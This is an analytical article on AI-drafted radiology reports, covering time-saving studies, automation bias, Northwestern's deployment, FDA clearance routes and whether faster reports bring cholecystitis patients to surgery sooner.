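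For patients with three or more findings, the time fell from 197.6 to 165.1 seconds. The published confidence interval for that difference, 31.6 to 33.4 seconds, looks far too narrow, because it would require two different radiologists' times to rise and fall almost identically from patient to patient.

The interval for the main result is probably too narrow as well. The analysis treats the 296 patients as independent, but the researchers randomized radiologists, only ten to each group. If two or three unusually quick typists landed in the AI group, their typing speed would shorten the time for every X-ray they read and account for part of the 27-second difference.

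The experts' preferences were also less clear than their ratings. For each of the 296 patients, the five experts had to choose between the assisted and unassisted reports. A majority preferred the assisted report in 54.3% of cases and the unassisted one in the other 45.7%, a split that could be due to chance. The ratings varied less with AI (a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.80), so the drafts may have helped mainly by preventing the worst reports.

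The most important difference may be in the diagnoses. The AI-assisted group diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients and the other group in 36.1%, a difference of about 48 patients, although both groups read the same X-rays. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. But the researchers had no CT scans or later test results to show whether the extra diagnoses were right. If many were wrong, the senior radiologists had to remove them, and the experiment didn't measure how long the seniors took.

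### A saving of 14 seconds

Hong's group, whose model did well in the expert reviews described earlier, also timed radiologists with and without the model's drafts. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, first without drafts and then with them. The average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The radiologists also found more of some abnormalities. Their sensitivity for pleural lesions, which affect the lining around the lungs, rose from 77.7% to 87.4%.

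The study's corresponding author disclosed being employed by the company behind the model, according to Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues, and other members of the team came from Soombit.ai and Kakaocorp. The reviewers gave the study a C on a scale from A to D because of this conflict of interest. They also rated its risk of bias from the reference standard as high, since the correct answers were labels from a public dataset. The conflict of interest doesn't make the recorded times wrong, but it is a good reason to look at how the team set up the comparison.

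One weakness is that every radiologist worked without drafts first, so by the second session they had more practice and had seen the X-rays before. A later study by Hong's group suggests how much practice can matter. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, five radiologists who had AI drafts throughout went from 25.8 seconds per X-ray at the start to 19.3 at the end. The model was the same, so the 25% drop in reading time came from the radiologists getting used to the work or to trusting the drafts. The share of drafts they accepted without changes also rose, from 54.6% to 60.2%.

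In the first study, the radiologists' reports also agreed with one another more closely when they had drafts. That isn't strong evidence of accuracy, because five people editing the same text will tend to produce similar reports. On one X-ray, three of the five had described a nodule when they worked alone. The term in the AI draft was "granulomatous calcifications," a sign of old, healed inflammation, and four of the five used it when they had the draft. The draft may well have been right, but the example shows that drafts can affect radiologists' conclusions as well as their speed.

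### How much a template saves

A radiologist who types every report from scratch has more to gain from a draft than one who starts from a form. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) separates the two effects. Eight readers, including medical students, reported on bedside chest X-rays in three ways:

| Way of reporting | Average time per X-ray |
|---|---|
| Free text | 88 s |
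| A structured form | 37 s |
| The same form with AI suggestions filled in | 25 s |

The form saved 51 seconds and the AI another 12. In an experiment that compared only the first and last rows, the AI would appear to save 63 seconds, though the form alone accounts for four-fifths of that. The AI's saving is still useful, because it cut the time for the form by about a third.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used the tougher comparison. A radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a draft or from a template for a normal scan, which the researchers describe as standard practice. The median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, or 24%. As with RaDialog, the results varied widely. One reader's mean time fell from 717 to 398 seconds and another's from 361 to 322, while the third's rose from 947 to 1,015.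 The third reader's median fell slightly, so a few very slow cases probably explain the rise.

In that experiment, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the drafts from the findings in the original reports, without seeing the scans, and then add mistakes to half of the drafts. Four of the seven researchers also work part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment would have differed. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving doctors wrong answers and counting how many the doctors accept.

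The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the best-known experiment in radiology, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
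|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap between the columns exists because right suggestions helped, not because wrong ones did harm. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Three in ten suggestions in the experiment were wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital would accept. I would guess that mistakes are harder to spot with a more accurate tool, since a radiologist who has signed 200 good drafts in a row has less reason to doubt the next one, but the experiment didn't test that.

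In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists with real mistakes made by commercial AI software. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm.

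Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings of these false alarms that there was no aneurysm, compared with only 7 with AI. Using AI also increased their recommendations for a follow-up MRI from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI, so experience protected them much better here than in the mammogram experiment.

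With the same software, the inexperienced readers also read faster and found all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it. A hospital could reasonably accept some extra MRI scans in return for that. However, the software missed no aneurysms in the chosen cases, so the experiment tested only the effect of false alarms. Many readers assumed that such software rarely misses an aneurysm and worried little about misses. That assumption would be dangerous with a draft that leaves out the fluid around an inflamed gallbladder.

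Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 12 cases, or 0.2% of those they assessed with AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. They replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

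These percentages aren't comparable with the mammogram results. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors follow it in half of those, the harm rate is 1% of all cases but 50% of the cases where the AI was wrong. A hospital can use the first figure to estimate how many patients could be harmed, and the second to judge how well review catches the AI's errors. A harm rate of 0.2% of all cases can occur even when review catches few errors, if the model is very accurate.

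Whether AI helps overall depends on how often it is right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that readers of X-rays gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would raise overall accuracy if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. Students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, twice the loss for readers overall.

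The CU Anschutz tool also suggests next steps, and a radiologist may reject a wrong finding but still follow a wrong recommendation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. Of those who chose the right category, 19.4% still changed the patient's management to match the AI's estimate. Residents chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

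None of these experiments used abdominal ultrasound. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that nobody has yet tested how sonographers respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions while scanning.

### Whether review catches the mistakes

The usual reply to concerns about mistakes in AI drafts is that a radiologist checks every draft before signing it, and CU Anschutz describes its tool's mistakes as easy to catch. The mammogram results don't test this well, because readers rated an image with a suggestion beside it instead of editing a report. Acosta and colleagues tested it more directly by planting one to three mistakes in half of their drafts. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

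Reports written with AI drafts averaged 0.27 errors (8 in 30 reports), and those written with templates averaged 0.38 (11 in 29). About 15 of the 30 drafts had planted mistakes, so the readers must have corrected many of them, unless the ones they left in were too minor to count.

But 8 and 11 are such small numbers that, by a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, real or not. Highlighting draws attention to invented findings but can't flag findings the draft omits. To learn how well review catches omissions, researchers would have to plant many more of them and count them separately.

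### When checking takes longer than writing

In some experiments, careful checking took up all the time that AI saved. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 18,680 chest X-rays that 11 radiologists read in their daily work, with software that marked abnormalities but didn't write reports. When the software found nothing, the average reading time was 10.8 seconds with AI and 13.1 without. When it found something, the average was 18.6 seconds with AI and 18.4 without. In an older study of health screening, *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after the hospitals added AI.

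An invented example shows when a draft report for an RUQ ultrasound would slow a radiologist down. Suppose she spends three minutes looking through the images, with or without a draft. Writing the report takes her another 90 seconds from scratch or 45 seconds from a template. Checking a draft takes 30 seconds, and if it is right, she signs it.

Now suppose the draft describes a normal gallbladder wall where she saw a thick one, and puts the stone in the wrong place. She spends 40 seconds going back to the images to make sure that she isn't the one who is wrong, and then writes the report herself:

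| | Typing from scratch | Starting from a template |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 90 s | 45 s |
| Good draft | 30 s (saves 60 s) | 30 s (saves 15 s) |
| Bad draft | 30 + 40 + 90 = 160 s (loses 70 s) | 30 + 40 + 45 = 115 s (loses 70 s) |
| Share of bad drafts at which the tool saves nothing | 60 ÷ 130 = 46% | 15 ÷ 85 = 18% |

If three drafts in ten were bad, the tool would save her an average of 21 seconds per report over typing from scratch, but it would take her about 10 seconds longer than a template. Most corrections are smaller than this one, so a real tool could probably produce more imperfect drafts and still save time. The tool's value still depends on how the radiologist works now, which a figure for the tool alone can't include.

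The example also assumes that she looks at the images just as carefully when she has a draft. She could save much more time by looking only at what the draft mentions and spending one minute on the images instead of three. If an experiment measured only time, this would look like a large improvement even if she missed findings.

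## AI-drafted reports in hospitals and their approval in the United States

Between November 2023 and April 2024, some radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, used AI drafts in their ordinary X-ray work. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 examinations these radiologists reported with a draft against 11,980 they had reported before they started using drafts. The average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, the 15.5% saving in Morton's article.

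The Northwestern model has about 211 million parameters, compared with LUMI's four billion. It receives the new X-ray and one earlier X-ray side by side, along with the reason for the examination and the name of the radiologist who will sign the report. It writes a draft in about three seconds, and the draft appears in the dictation software the radiologists already use.

### How firm the 15.5% is

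The saving of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds, or 4% to 27%. The range is wide for nearly 24,000 examinations because it depends more on the number of radiologists, which was small. Twelve read the chest X-rays, which made up four-fifths of the total, and 15 read the others. Their use of the drafts also varied widely, with the middle half of the chest readers using them for between 49 and 938 examinations each. When the researchers left out each radiologist in turn, the saving stayed close to 30 seconds, so no single person accounts for it.

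Huang and colleagues put the total saving at more than 63 hours, but they also give it as the difference between roughly 79 and 67 eight-hour shifts, which is about 96 hours. Saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 examinations would come to 98 hours, whereas 63 hours would mean only 19 seconds per examination. Perhaps the 63 hours come from the logged times, in which the heaviest users count most, while the 29.4 seconds come from the statistical model, which weights the radiologists more equally. In that case, the radiologists who used the drafts most saved less time per report than the rest.

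*Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025) quotes the radiologist Samir Abboud, one of the researchers, as saying that the tool doubled his and his colleagues' efficiency. Northwestern University used the remark as a heading in *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025). Doubling efficiency would mean halving the time per report. Abboud may have saved that much himself, but the average saving was less than a third as large.

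The university also describes the drafts as 95% complete, but the words radiologists added, removed or replaced came to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits were presumably stylistic. The researchers found no sign that drafts saved less time on the X-rays that needed more editing.

Radiologists rated the quality of 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or wording between the 400 assisted reports and the 400 others. Corrections after signing were about equally rare, at 17 with drafts and 16 without. But 400 reports per group are too few to reveal a modest change. For example, if 5% of reports in both groups had a serious error, the comparison couldn't rule out a true increase of about three percentage points.

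### What randomization would add

At Northwestern, a radiologist got the draft by selecting a template, so she could choose which X-rays to use it for. This choice alone can make the draft appear to save time. Suppose half of her X-rays are easy and take 100 seconds each, and the other half are hard and take 300, for an average of 200. If she uses the draft for 70% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, the X-rays she reports with it will average 173 seconds, 14% less than before, even if the draft saves her no time.

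Nothing suggests that Northwestern's radiologists chose this way, and documentation times fell for many kinds of abnormality. But the researchers matched the two sets of X-rays only by radiologist and by whether they showed the chest, so one set could still have been harder to read than the other.

The other problem is that all the unassisted reports came first, as in the first timing study by Hong's group, so practice or a quieter season could explain some of the time saved. The researchers therefore also looked at colleagues in the same sections who didn't use drafts and found no evidence that their speed changed, which makes a general speed-up less likely. Still, the first radiologists to use a new tool may differ from those who don't use it.

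In a randomized trial, a computer would randomly select which X-rays the radiologist reads with a draft. With enough X-rays, hard cases and busy days would be spread evenly across both groups, and the groups would be similar in everything except the draft. Such trials are rare. Only one of the 21 studies that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed was randomized, and it tested AI in breast cancer screening. None of the 21 measured what happened to patients.

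The average time saved also depends on how many patients are ill. In the prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, software that marked abnormalities saved 2.3 seconds when it found nothing and added 0.2 seconds when it found something. At those rates, the average saving would be 1.8 seconds if the software found nothing on 80% of X-rays, and about half a second if it found nothing on 30%. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues also found that time savings came mostly from normal examinations. An emergency department that sends mainly patients with severe pain for an RUQ ultrasound might therefore save less time than a clinic where most scans are normal, though drafted reports could affect reading time differently from marked abnormalities.

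### Alerts for a collapsed lung

A draft can describe how serious a finding is, so software can search its text for emergencies. Northwestern tried this with pneumothorax, air around the lung that can collapse it. From February to April 2024, the software screened 97,651 X-rays in the background without showing clinicians its alerts.

It looked for cases that were both unexpected and serious enough for a call to the patient's doctors. The software had flagged 24 of the 33 such cases in the radiologists' final reports, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain.

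The specificity was 99.9%, but only about one X-ray in 3,000 showed an urgent pneumothorax, so the share of alerts that were correct is a more useful measure. The software raised 78 alerts, about one a day. Of these, 56 (72%) were for a real pneumothorax, but only 24 met all the criteria for an urgent one. A doctor could probably manage one alert a day across 12 hospitals, even if many were unnecessary.

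Alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. The emergency department sent home one patient with a large pneumothorax and called them back six hours later, which an alert might have prevented. Nobody saw the alerts during the test, so it measured how quickly the software could warn doctors, not whether patients got treatment sooner.

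### Aidoc's First Read

Aidoc, a company that sells AI software to hospitals, released results for First Read, its report-drafting software, on 30 November 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the preliminary study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray examinations. Specialist radiologists rated the finished reports without knowing which had involved First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review system.

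| | Reviewer disagreed with the report | Clinically important disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CT without First Read | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| CT with First Read | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray without First Read | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Chest X-ray with First Read | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Important disagreements were 45% less common on CT (two fewer per 100 reports) and 31% less common on X-rays (1.5 fewer per 100 reports).

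Reviewers at Northwestern, by contrast, saw no difference in quality. The two results are compatible because the Northwestern review was too small to detect an improvement of this size. With 400 reports in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference about as large as a fall from 4.8% to 3.3%.

The study covered 20,000 examinations, so chance is a smaller concern than how the two groups were formed. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, they may have used it for easier scans, which also cause fewer disagreements. Agreement between two radiologists also doesn't prove that either is right. The figures come from Aidoc, which makes First Read, so a repeat of the study by a hospital with no stake in the product would be more informative than another 20,000 examinations from the company.

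### When drafting software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whether a product is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A product intended for diagnosing or treating disease is a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images.

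A program that only tidies up a radiologist's dictation, and never receives the scan, may therefore fall outside the device rules. The rules almost certainly cover a program that drafts findings from the scan, because it analyzes an image to help make a diagnosis. This is so even if a radiologist edits every word, although the review may reduce the risk.

General-purpose VLMs are harder to classify. Many can describe an uploaded X-ray, whether or not their makers advertise them for diagnosis. In August 2026, according to RT Medical, Mosaic Clinical Technologies asked the FDA to state when a VLM that analyzes medical images becomes a device that needs authorization before sale. Mosaic is the technology division of Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the United States, and has a commercial interest in the answer. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging*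 describes the division's own product, Mosaic Drafting, which drafts preliminary results from X-rays and head CTs for physicians to confirm.

### What clearance requires

Once software counts as a device, the requirements depend on its risk. The FDA has three risk classes, and Dreyer, in *Narrow vs Generative AI*, a 2024 presentation to an FDA advisory committee, lists three main routes to the market:

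- In the 510(k) process, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.
- The De Novo process is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. Once the FDA has authorized such a device, later products can use it as their predicate.
- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The company has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies.

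Most AI for radiology has gone through the first route. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of clearance files, describes a product that notifies doctors about urgent scans. Its maker tested it on 394 stored cases from six US sites, aiming for at least 80% sensitivity and specificity. The product reached 94.2% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity, and sent notifications faster than its predicate. So the FDA can clear a product based on tests on a few hundred stored scans, without anyone tracking whether patients did better.

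That is normal for these devices. MIT-led researchers found only three FDA-authorized AI devices, out of 1,357, whose makers had tested whether they improve patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. More than three-quarters of the 1,357 devices are for radiology.

Tests like the one with 394 cases suit software that answers a single question, but a draft report has to address many. Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that First Read is meant to cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays. A company would need to search about 50,000 X-rays to collect 50 examples of a finding that appears on one in 1,000. It would also have to decide how to grade a draft that correctly identifies a lesion but puts it on the wrong side.

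A company can avoid much of this by seeking clearance for a tool that does less. The FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool uses a broadly trained model but only detects and marks four categories of abnormality, and a radiologist still writes the report.

Some in the industry consider the process too restrictive. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a petition for an exemption from the notice that companies must file before selling such a device. The petitioners argue that manufacturers often offer US hospitals only a narrow part of what their products can do. An exemption would get broader tools to hospitals sooner, but companies would no longer have to show test results to an outside body at that stage.

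### Why Breakthrough Device Designation is not clearance

The FDA can give a device Breakthrough Device Designation while the company is still developing it. The program is for technology that could significantly improve the diagnosis or treatment of severe disease, and participating companies get priority when they consult the FDA. A designated device must still go through one of the three routes above before its maker can market it.

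At least three companies that make drafting software announced designations in 2026:

| Software | Announced | Status in the company's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR (Mosaic) | March | Designated, with no date for clearance |
| First Read (Aidoc) | June | Investigational, not cleared |
| Draft reporting software (Harrison.ai) | November | Investigational, not cleared |

The designation can also be narrower than the product. Aidoc (2026) describes First Read as a broad tool for chest X-rays, but its designation covers four life-threatening findings. The designation doesn't mention CT, although the larger improvement in Aidoc's November results was on CT.

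Mosaic Clinical Technologies said its breakthrough designation would bring prioritized interaction with the FDA over clearance. ReachMD's *FDA Breakthrough Designation for Cognita CXR* (2026) noted that the company gave no timeline for clearance or availability. In the company's own tests, radiologists worked 18% more efficiently with Cognita CXR and detected 16% to 65% more of certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*.

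*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorization. Companies may still be developing or testing many of the others, so the remaining 84% have not necessarily failed. Harrison.ai has clearance for two of its four designated products, but not for the drafting software.

According to the same announcement, drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, about three times the saving at Northwestern. Part of the difference may not be due to the quality of the model, because a pilot study can leave out interruptions, unusual cases and drafts that fail to arrive, and the comparison was with unaided reading.

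Harrison.ai also found that its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 findings that need action. This is a reason to expect better reports, but 63% is an upper limit on the share of missed abnormalities the drafts could help radiologists catch, because a radiologist has to notice and believe the extra finding. The figure also leaves out automation bias, which could make a radiologist overlook an abnormality she would have seen without the draft.

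Palmer (2026) points out in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that generative AI is also harder to validate with the usual methods. Older software highlights a spot for the radiologist to examine and describe, while the newer models process the whole image and draft many of the findings.

### The regulatory status of the CU Anschutz tool

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced FDA clearance for software that drafts a complete radiology report from images. This category isn't perfectly distinct, because a cleared program can supply measurements or findings that other software puts into a report. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) describes DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software as a cleared program that does this.

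There also appears to be no public record of an FDA clearance or Breakthrough designation for the CU Anschutz tool, which isn't surprising for university research. Scientists can test software on stored scans and publish the results without clearance, and Northwestern's radiologists used their hospital's own model on current patients under a study protocol that an ethics board had approved. But a company such as Bai's partner Siemens Healthineers would almost certainly need FDA authorization to sell the tool to US hospitals, because the tool analyzes images and names diagnoses.

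The application would have to define what the tool is for. Detecting gallstones is a fairly narrow use that a company could test against existing scans, while drafting a report on 16 diagnoses is much broader. The prognosis and suggested next steps would need separate evidence, since a tool can correctly recognize an inflamed gallbladder and still recommend the wrong treatment. A company could leave both out of its first application and add them later.

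The CU Anschutz researchers say the tool still needs testing in real emergency care. They also want to study how working with it affects accuracy, efficiency and patients. In emergency care, blood results may arrive after the ultrasound, which stored records can hide. The tool would then have to write its draft without those results.

The researchers could first run the tool on new emergency scans without showing anyone the drafts, as Northwestern did with its alerts. This would measure the tool's own accuracy at little risk to patients. It couldn't measure time saved or automation bias, because both depend on a radiologist seeing the draft.

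## Whether a faster report would bring patients to surgery sooner

Carlson writes that patients with acute cholecystitis need emergency surgery right away, and that the CU Anschutz tool could help them get it faster. Surgeons prefer to operate early, but that usually means within days. The *2020 World Society of Emergency Surgery updated guidelines* recommend removing the gallbladder by keyhole surgery as soon as possible, within seven days of admission and ten days of the first symptoms. If that isn't possible, they suggest waiting at least six weeks after the patient first came in.

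Other guidelines differ, but none sets a limit in hours from the scan. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends surgery within seven days of diagnosis, according to *Hot Gallbladders, Cool Outcomes*. The international Tokyo Guidelines of 2018 recommend early surgery for any patient who can withstand it, however long ago the symptoms began, as *Utility of Tokyo Guidelines 2018 in early laparoscopic cholecystectomy* explains. Denmark dropped its five-day limit in 2022, according to *Complications associated with late acute cholecystectomy* (Noer, Hyllegaard and Sanberg, 2026).

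*Early Versus Delayed Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy for Acute Calculous Cholecystitis* describes a stricter target as ideal, which is surgery within 72 hours of the first symptoms. Many patients spend most of that time at home. Someone who arrives after two days of pain has 24 hours left, so a delay of several hours could matter.

### The true emergencies

Some patients can't wait for the next day's operating list. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, advises considering urgent surgery for patients at high risk of gangrene. It reports that the gallbladder perforates in 10% of cases, and for these it suggests draining the infected fluid through the skin or operating sooner. Kolokotronis and Pantelis (2026) also stress controlling the infection quickly after a perforation.

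However, the sickest patients often don't go straight to surgery. The 2020 guidelines recommend against keyhole surgery during septic shock, when an infection has caused a dangerous fall in blood pressure. For patients whose organs are failing, the Tokyo Guidelines reserve early surgery for a carefully selected few at advanced centers, according to *Technical Evolution, Clinical Application, and Outcomes of Endoscopic Transpapillary Gallbladder Drainage*. A faster report could still help patients who don't have early surgery by speeding up drainage or intensive care.

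To help these patients most, software would have to separate them from the larger number with ordinary cholecystitis. Doctors miss most gangrene before surgery. Wang and colleagues found three studies of AI that predicts gangrene directly, but none tested prospectively whether the predictions changed patients' outcomes.

### What the ACDC trial compared

The main randomized evidence on timing is the ACDC trial, reported in *Acute Cholecystitis* (Gutt, Encke and colleagues, 2013). The trial randomly assigned 618 patients at 35 centers in Germany and Slovenia either to surgery within 24 hours of admission or to antibiotics followed by surgery 7 to 45 days later. On average, the first group had surgery after 0.6 days and the second after 25.1 days.

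Within 75 days, 11.8% of the early group and 34.4% of the delayed group had complications. These rates count 15 patients with unknown outcomes as having had one. Without those patients, the rates are 11.6% and 31.3%. The complications included the following:

| Patients with each complication | Early surgery (303 patients) | Delayed surgery (300 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain lasting more than 72 hours | 7 | 30 |
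| Signs of infection lasting more than 72 hours | 17 | 35 |
| Inflammation of the gallbladder or bile ducts | 4 | 31 |
| Septic shock | 0 | 4 |
| Bile leak | 3 | 1 |
| Repeat abdominal surgery | 3 | 4 |
| Death | 1 | 1 |

Most of the difference came from illness that continued or returned while the gallbladder was still in place. Surgical complications were about equally common in both groups. Early surgery also cut the total hospital stay from 10.0 to 5.4 days. Together, these results make a strong case against sending patients home for weeks before surgery.

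But the trial provides little evidence about a delay of minutes or hours. It didn't compare surgery after six hours with surgery after 20, and it excluded patients with septic shock, an abscess or a perforated gallbladder, whom waiting could harm most. Gutt and colleagues call surgery within 24 hours optimal but consider it feasible to postpone the operation for logistical reasons.

Borzellino, Khuri and colleagues (2021) pooled randomized trials in *Timing of early laparoscopic cholecystectomy for acute calculous cholecystitis* to see whether operating at the very start of the illness had a benefit. According to the review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, they found that surgery within 24 hours of admission reduced complications only if it was also within 72 hours of the first symptoms.

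The same review cites Swedish registry data on injuries to the bile duct, one of the most serious mistakes in gallbladder surgery. These injuries occurred in 0.17% of operations done on the day of admission, 0.67% of those done three days later and 0.93% of those done after five days or more. Surgeons may have operated first on the easier cases, so waiting probably didn't cause the whole increase.

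### How long patients wait now

*Radiology Imaging Adds Time and Diagnostic Uncertainty* (Cannata, Love and colleagues, 2024) studied two US emergency departments whose physicians scanned the gallbladder at the bedside. Surgeons usually also wanted a radiology scan before admitting a patient. For patients whose bedside scan showed cholecystitis, the median time from arrival was 107 minutes to that scan and 313 minutes to the radiology result. The 313 minutes include the wait for the second scan as well as the time to report it.

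The radiology report missed the disease in 25 of the 41 patients who had both. Those 25 didn't wait significantly longer for surgery than the other 16. With so few patients, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of several hours. Still, it suggests that the surgeons often relied on other evidence, such as the examination and blood tests.

Waits for radiology can be much longer. In *The Accuracy of Point-of-Care Ultrasound (POCUS) in Acute Gallbladder Disease*, the median time from a bedside scan to the radiology report was 5.8 hours, and the longest was nearly 55 hours. Five patients had no radiology scan, and their operations began an average of 2.3 hours after the bedside scan. Those five may have been unusually clear or urgent cases.

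The next step is to request a surgeon. *Impact of a POCUS-first versus CT-first approach* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,627 patients with mild cholecystitis at a Taiwanese hospital. The emergency team requested a surgeon a median of 7.1 hours after arrival. Among patients who had a bedside ultrasound first, the request came after 5.7 hours if the scan was done within an hour of arrival and after 10.1 hours if it was done later.

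The scan may not account for all of the 4.4 hours, because physicians who scan early may also be quicker to call a surgeon, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital also usually waited for a CT scan before making the formal request, so a faster ultrasound report might have changed little there.

In an emergency department that calls surgeons promptly, a faster reading could help more. Jenkins, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Radiology-to-Surgical Consultation Timing for Suspected Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* that physicians at a US hospital ordered a surgical consultation a median of 31 minutes after the end of a scan that showed appendicitis. When the records included a preliminary reading before the order, the order followed it by a median of about ten minutes. But physicians don't have to wait for imaging to consult a surgeon. A summary from the American College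 of Surgeons recommends a surgical consultation for anyone with suspected cholecystitis.

The patient then waits for an operating room. Earlier studies cited by Huang and colleagues found that patients typically had surgery 10 to 34 hours after arrival. *Association Between Hepatobiliary Scintigraphy and Delays in Operative Management in Acute Cholecystitis* (Warner, Aleman Espino and colleagues, 2026) looked at a US community hospital that rarely did non-emergency operations at night. Patients without complications such as a blocked bile duct waited an average of 31.2 hours from admission to surgery, or 59.5 hours if they also had a nuclear medicine scan.

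That scan requires several hours of fasting and a special team, which worked only during the day. If a better ultrasound report made the scan unnecessary, the patient might have surgery a day sooner. A more accurate tool could therefore save far more time than a faster one. The 28-hour difference is probably an overestimate, though. Doctors tend to order the extra scan for unclear cases, which take longer anyway. Warner and colleagues also stopped reviewing charts once they had a statistically significant result, which tends to exaggerate differences.

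### Ten minutes out of 22 hours

The timeline below is invented, but its totals are within the range of published waits. It compares a normal day with a night when the report has to wait:

| Step | Normal day | Overnight delay |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to start of scan | 90 min | 90 min |
| Scan | 30 min | 30 min |
| End of scan to report | 20 min | 360 min |
| Report to surgeon | 120 min | 120 min |
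| Surgeon to operation | 1,080 min | 1,080 min |
| Total | 1,340 min | 1,680 min |
| Saved by halving the report time | 10 min (0.7%) | 180 min (10.7%) |

On the normal day, halving the report time brings the operation forward by ten minutes out of more than 22 hours. With the overnight delay, it saves three hours out of 28.

Faster writing usually can't save even this much time. If the radiologist takes 90 seconds to write a report, a perfect draft can save at most 90 seconds of the 20 minutes. The patient could save more time if she also finished the reports ahead of theirs sooner. But faster writing won't shorten a six-hour delay that occurs because no radiologist is working.

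The software could instead send its draft straight to the emergency physician, which would save nearly all of the six hours. The physician would then have to act on a report that no radiologist had checked.

Operating rooms also don't start an operation the moment a patient is ready. Suppose a hospital fills its daily list at 7 a.m. and reports arrive evenly around the clock. If every report came ten minutes sooner, one patient in 144 would move to the previous day's list, and the rest would gain nothing. If every report came three hours sooner, one patient in eight would gain a day. The average time saved would still be ten minutes or three hours, but most patients would not have surgery any sooner.

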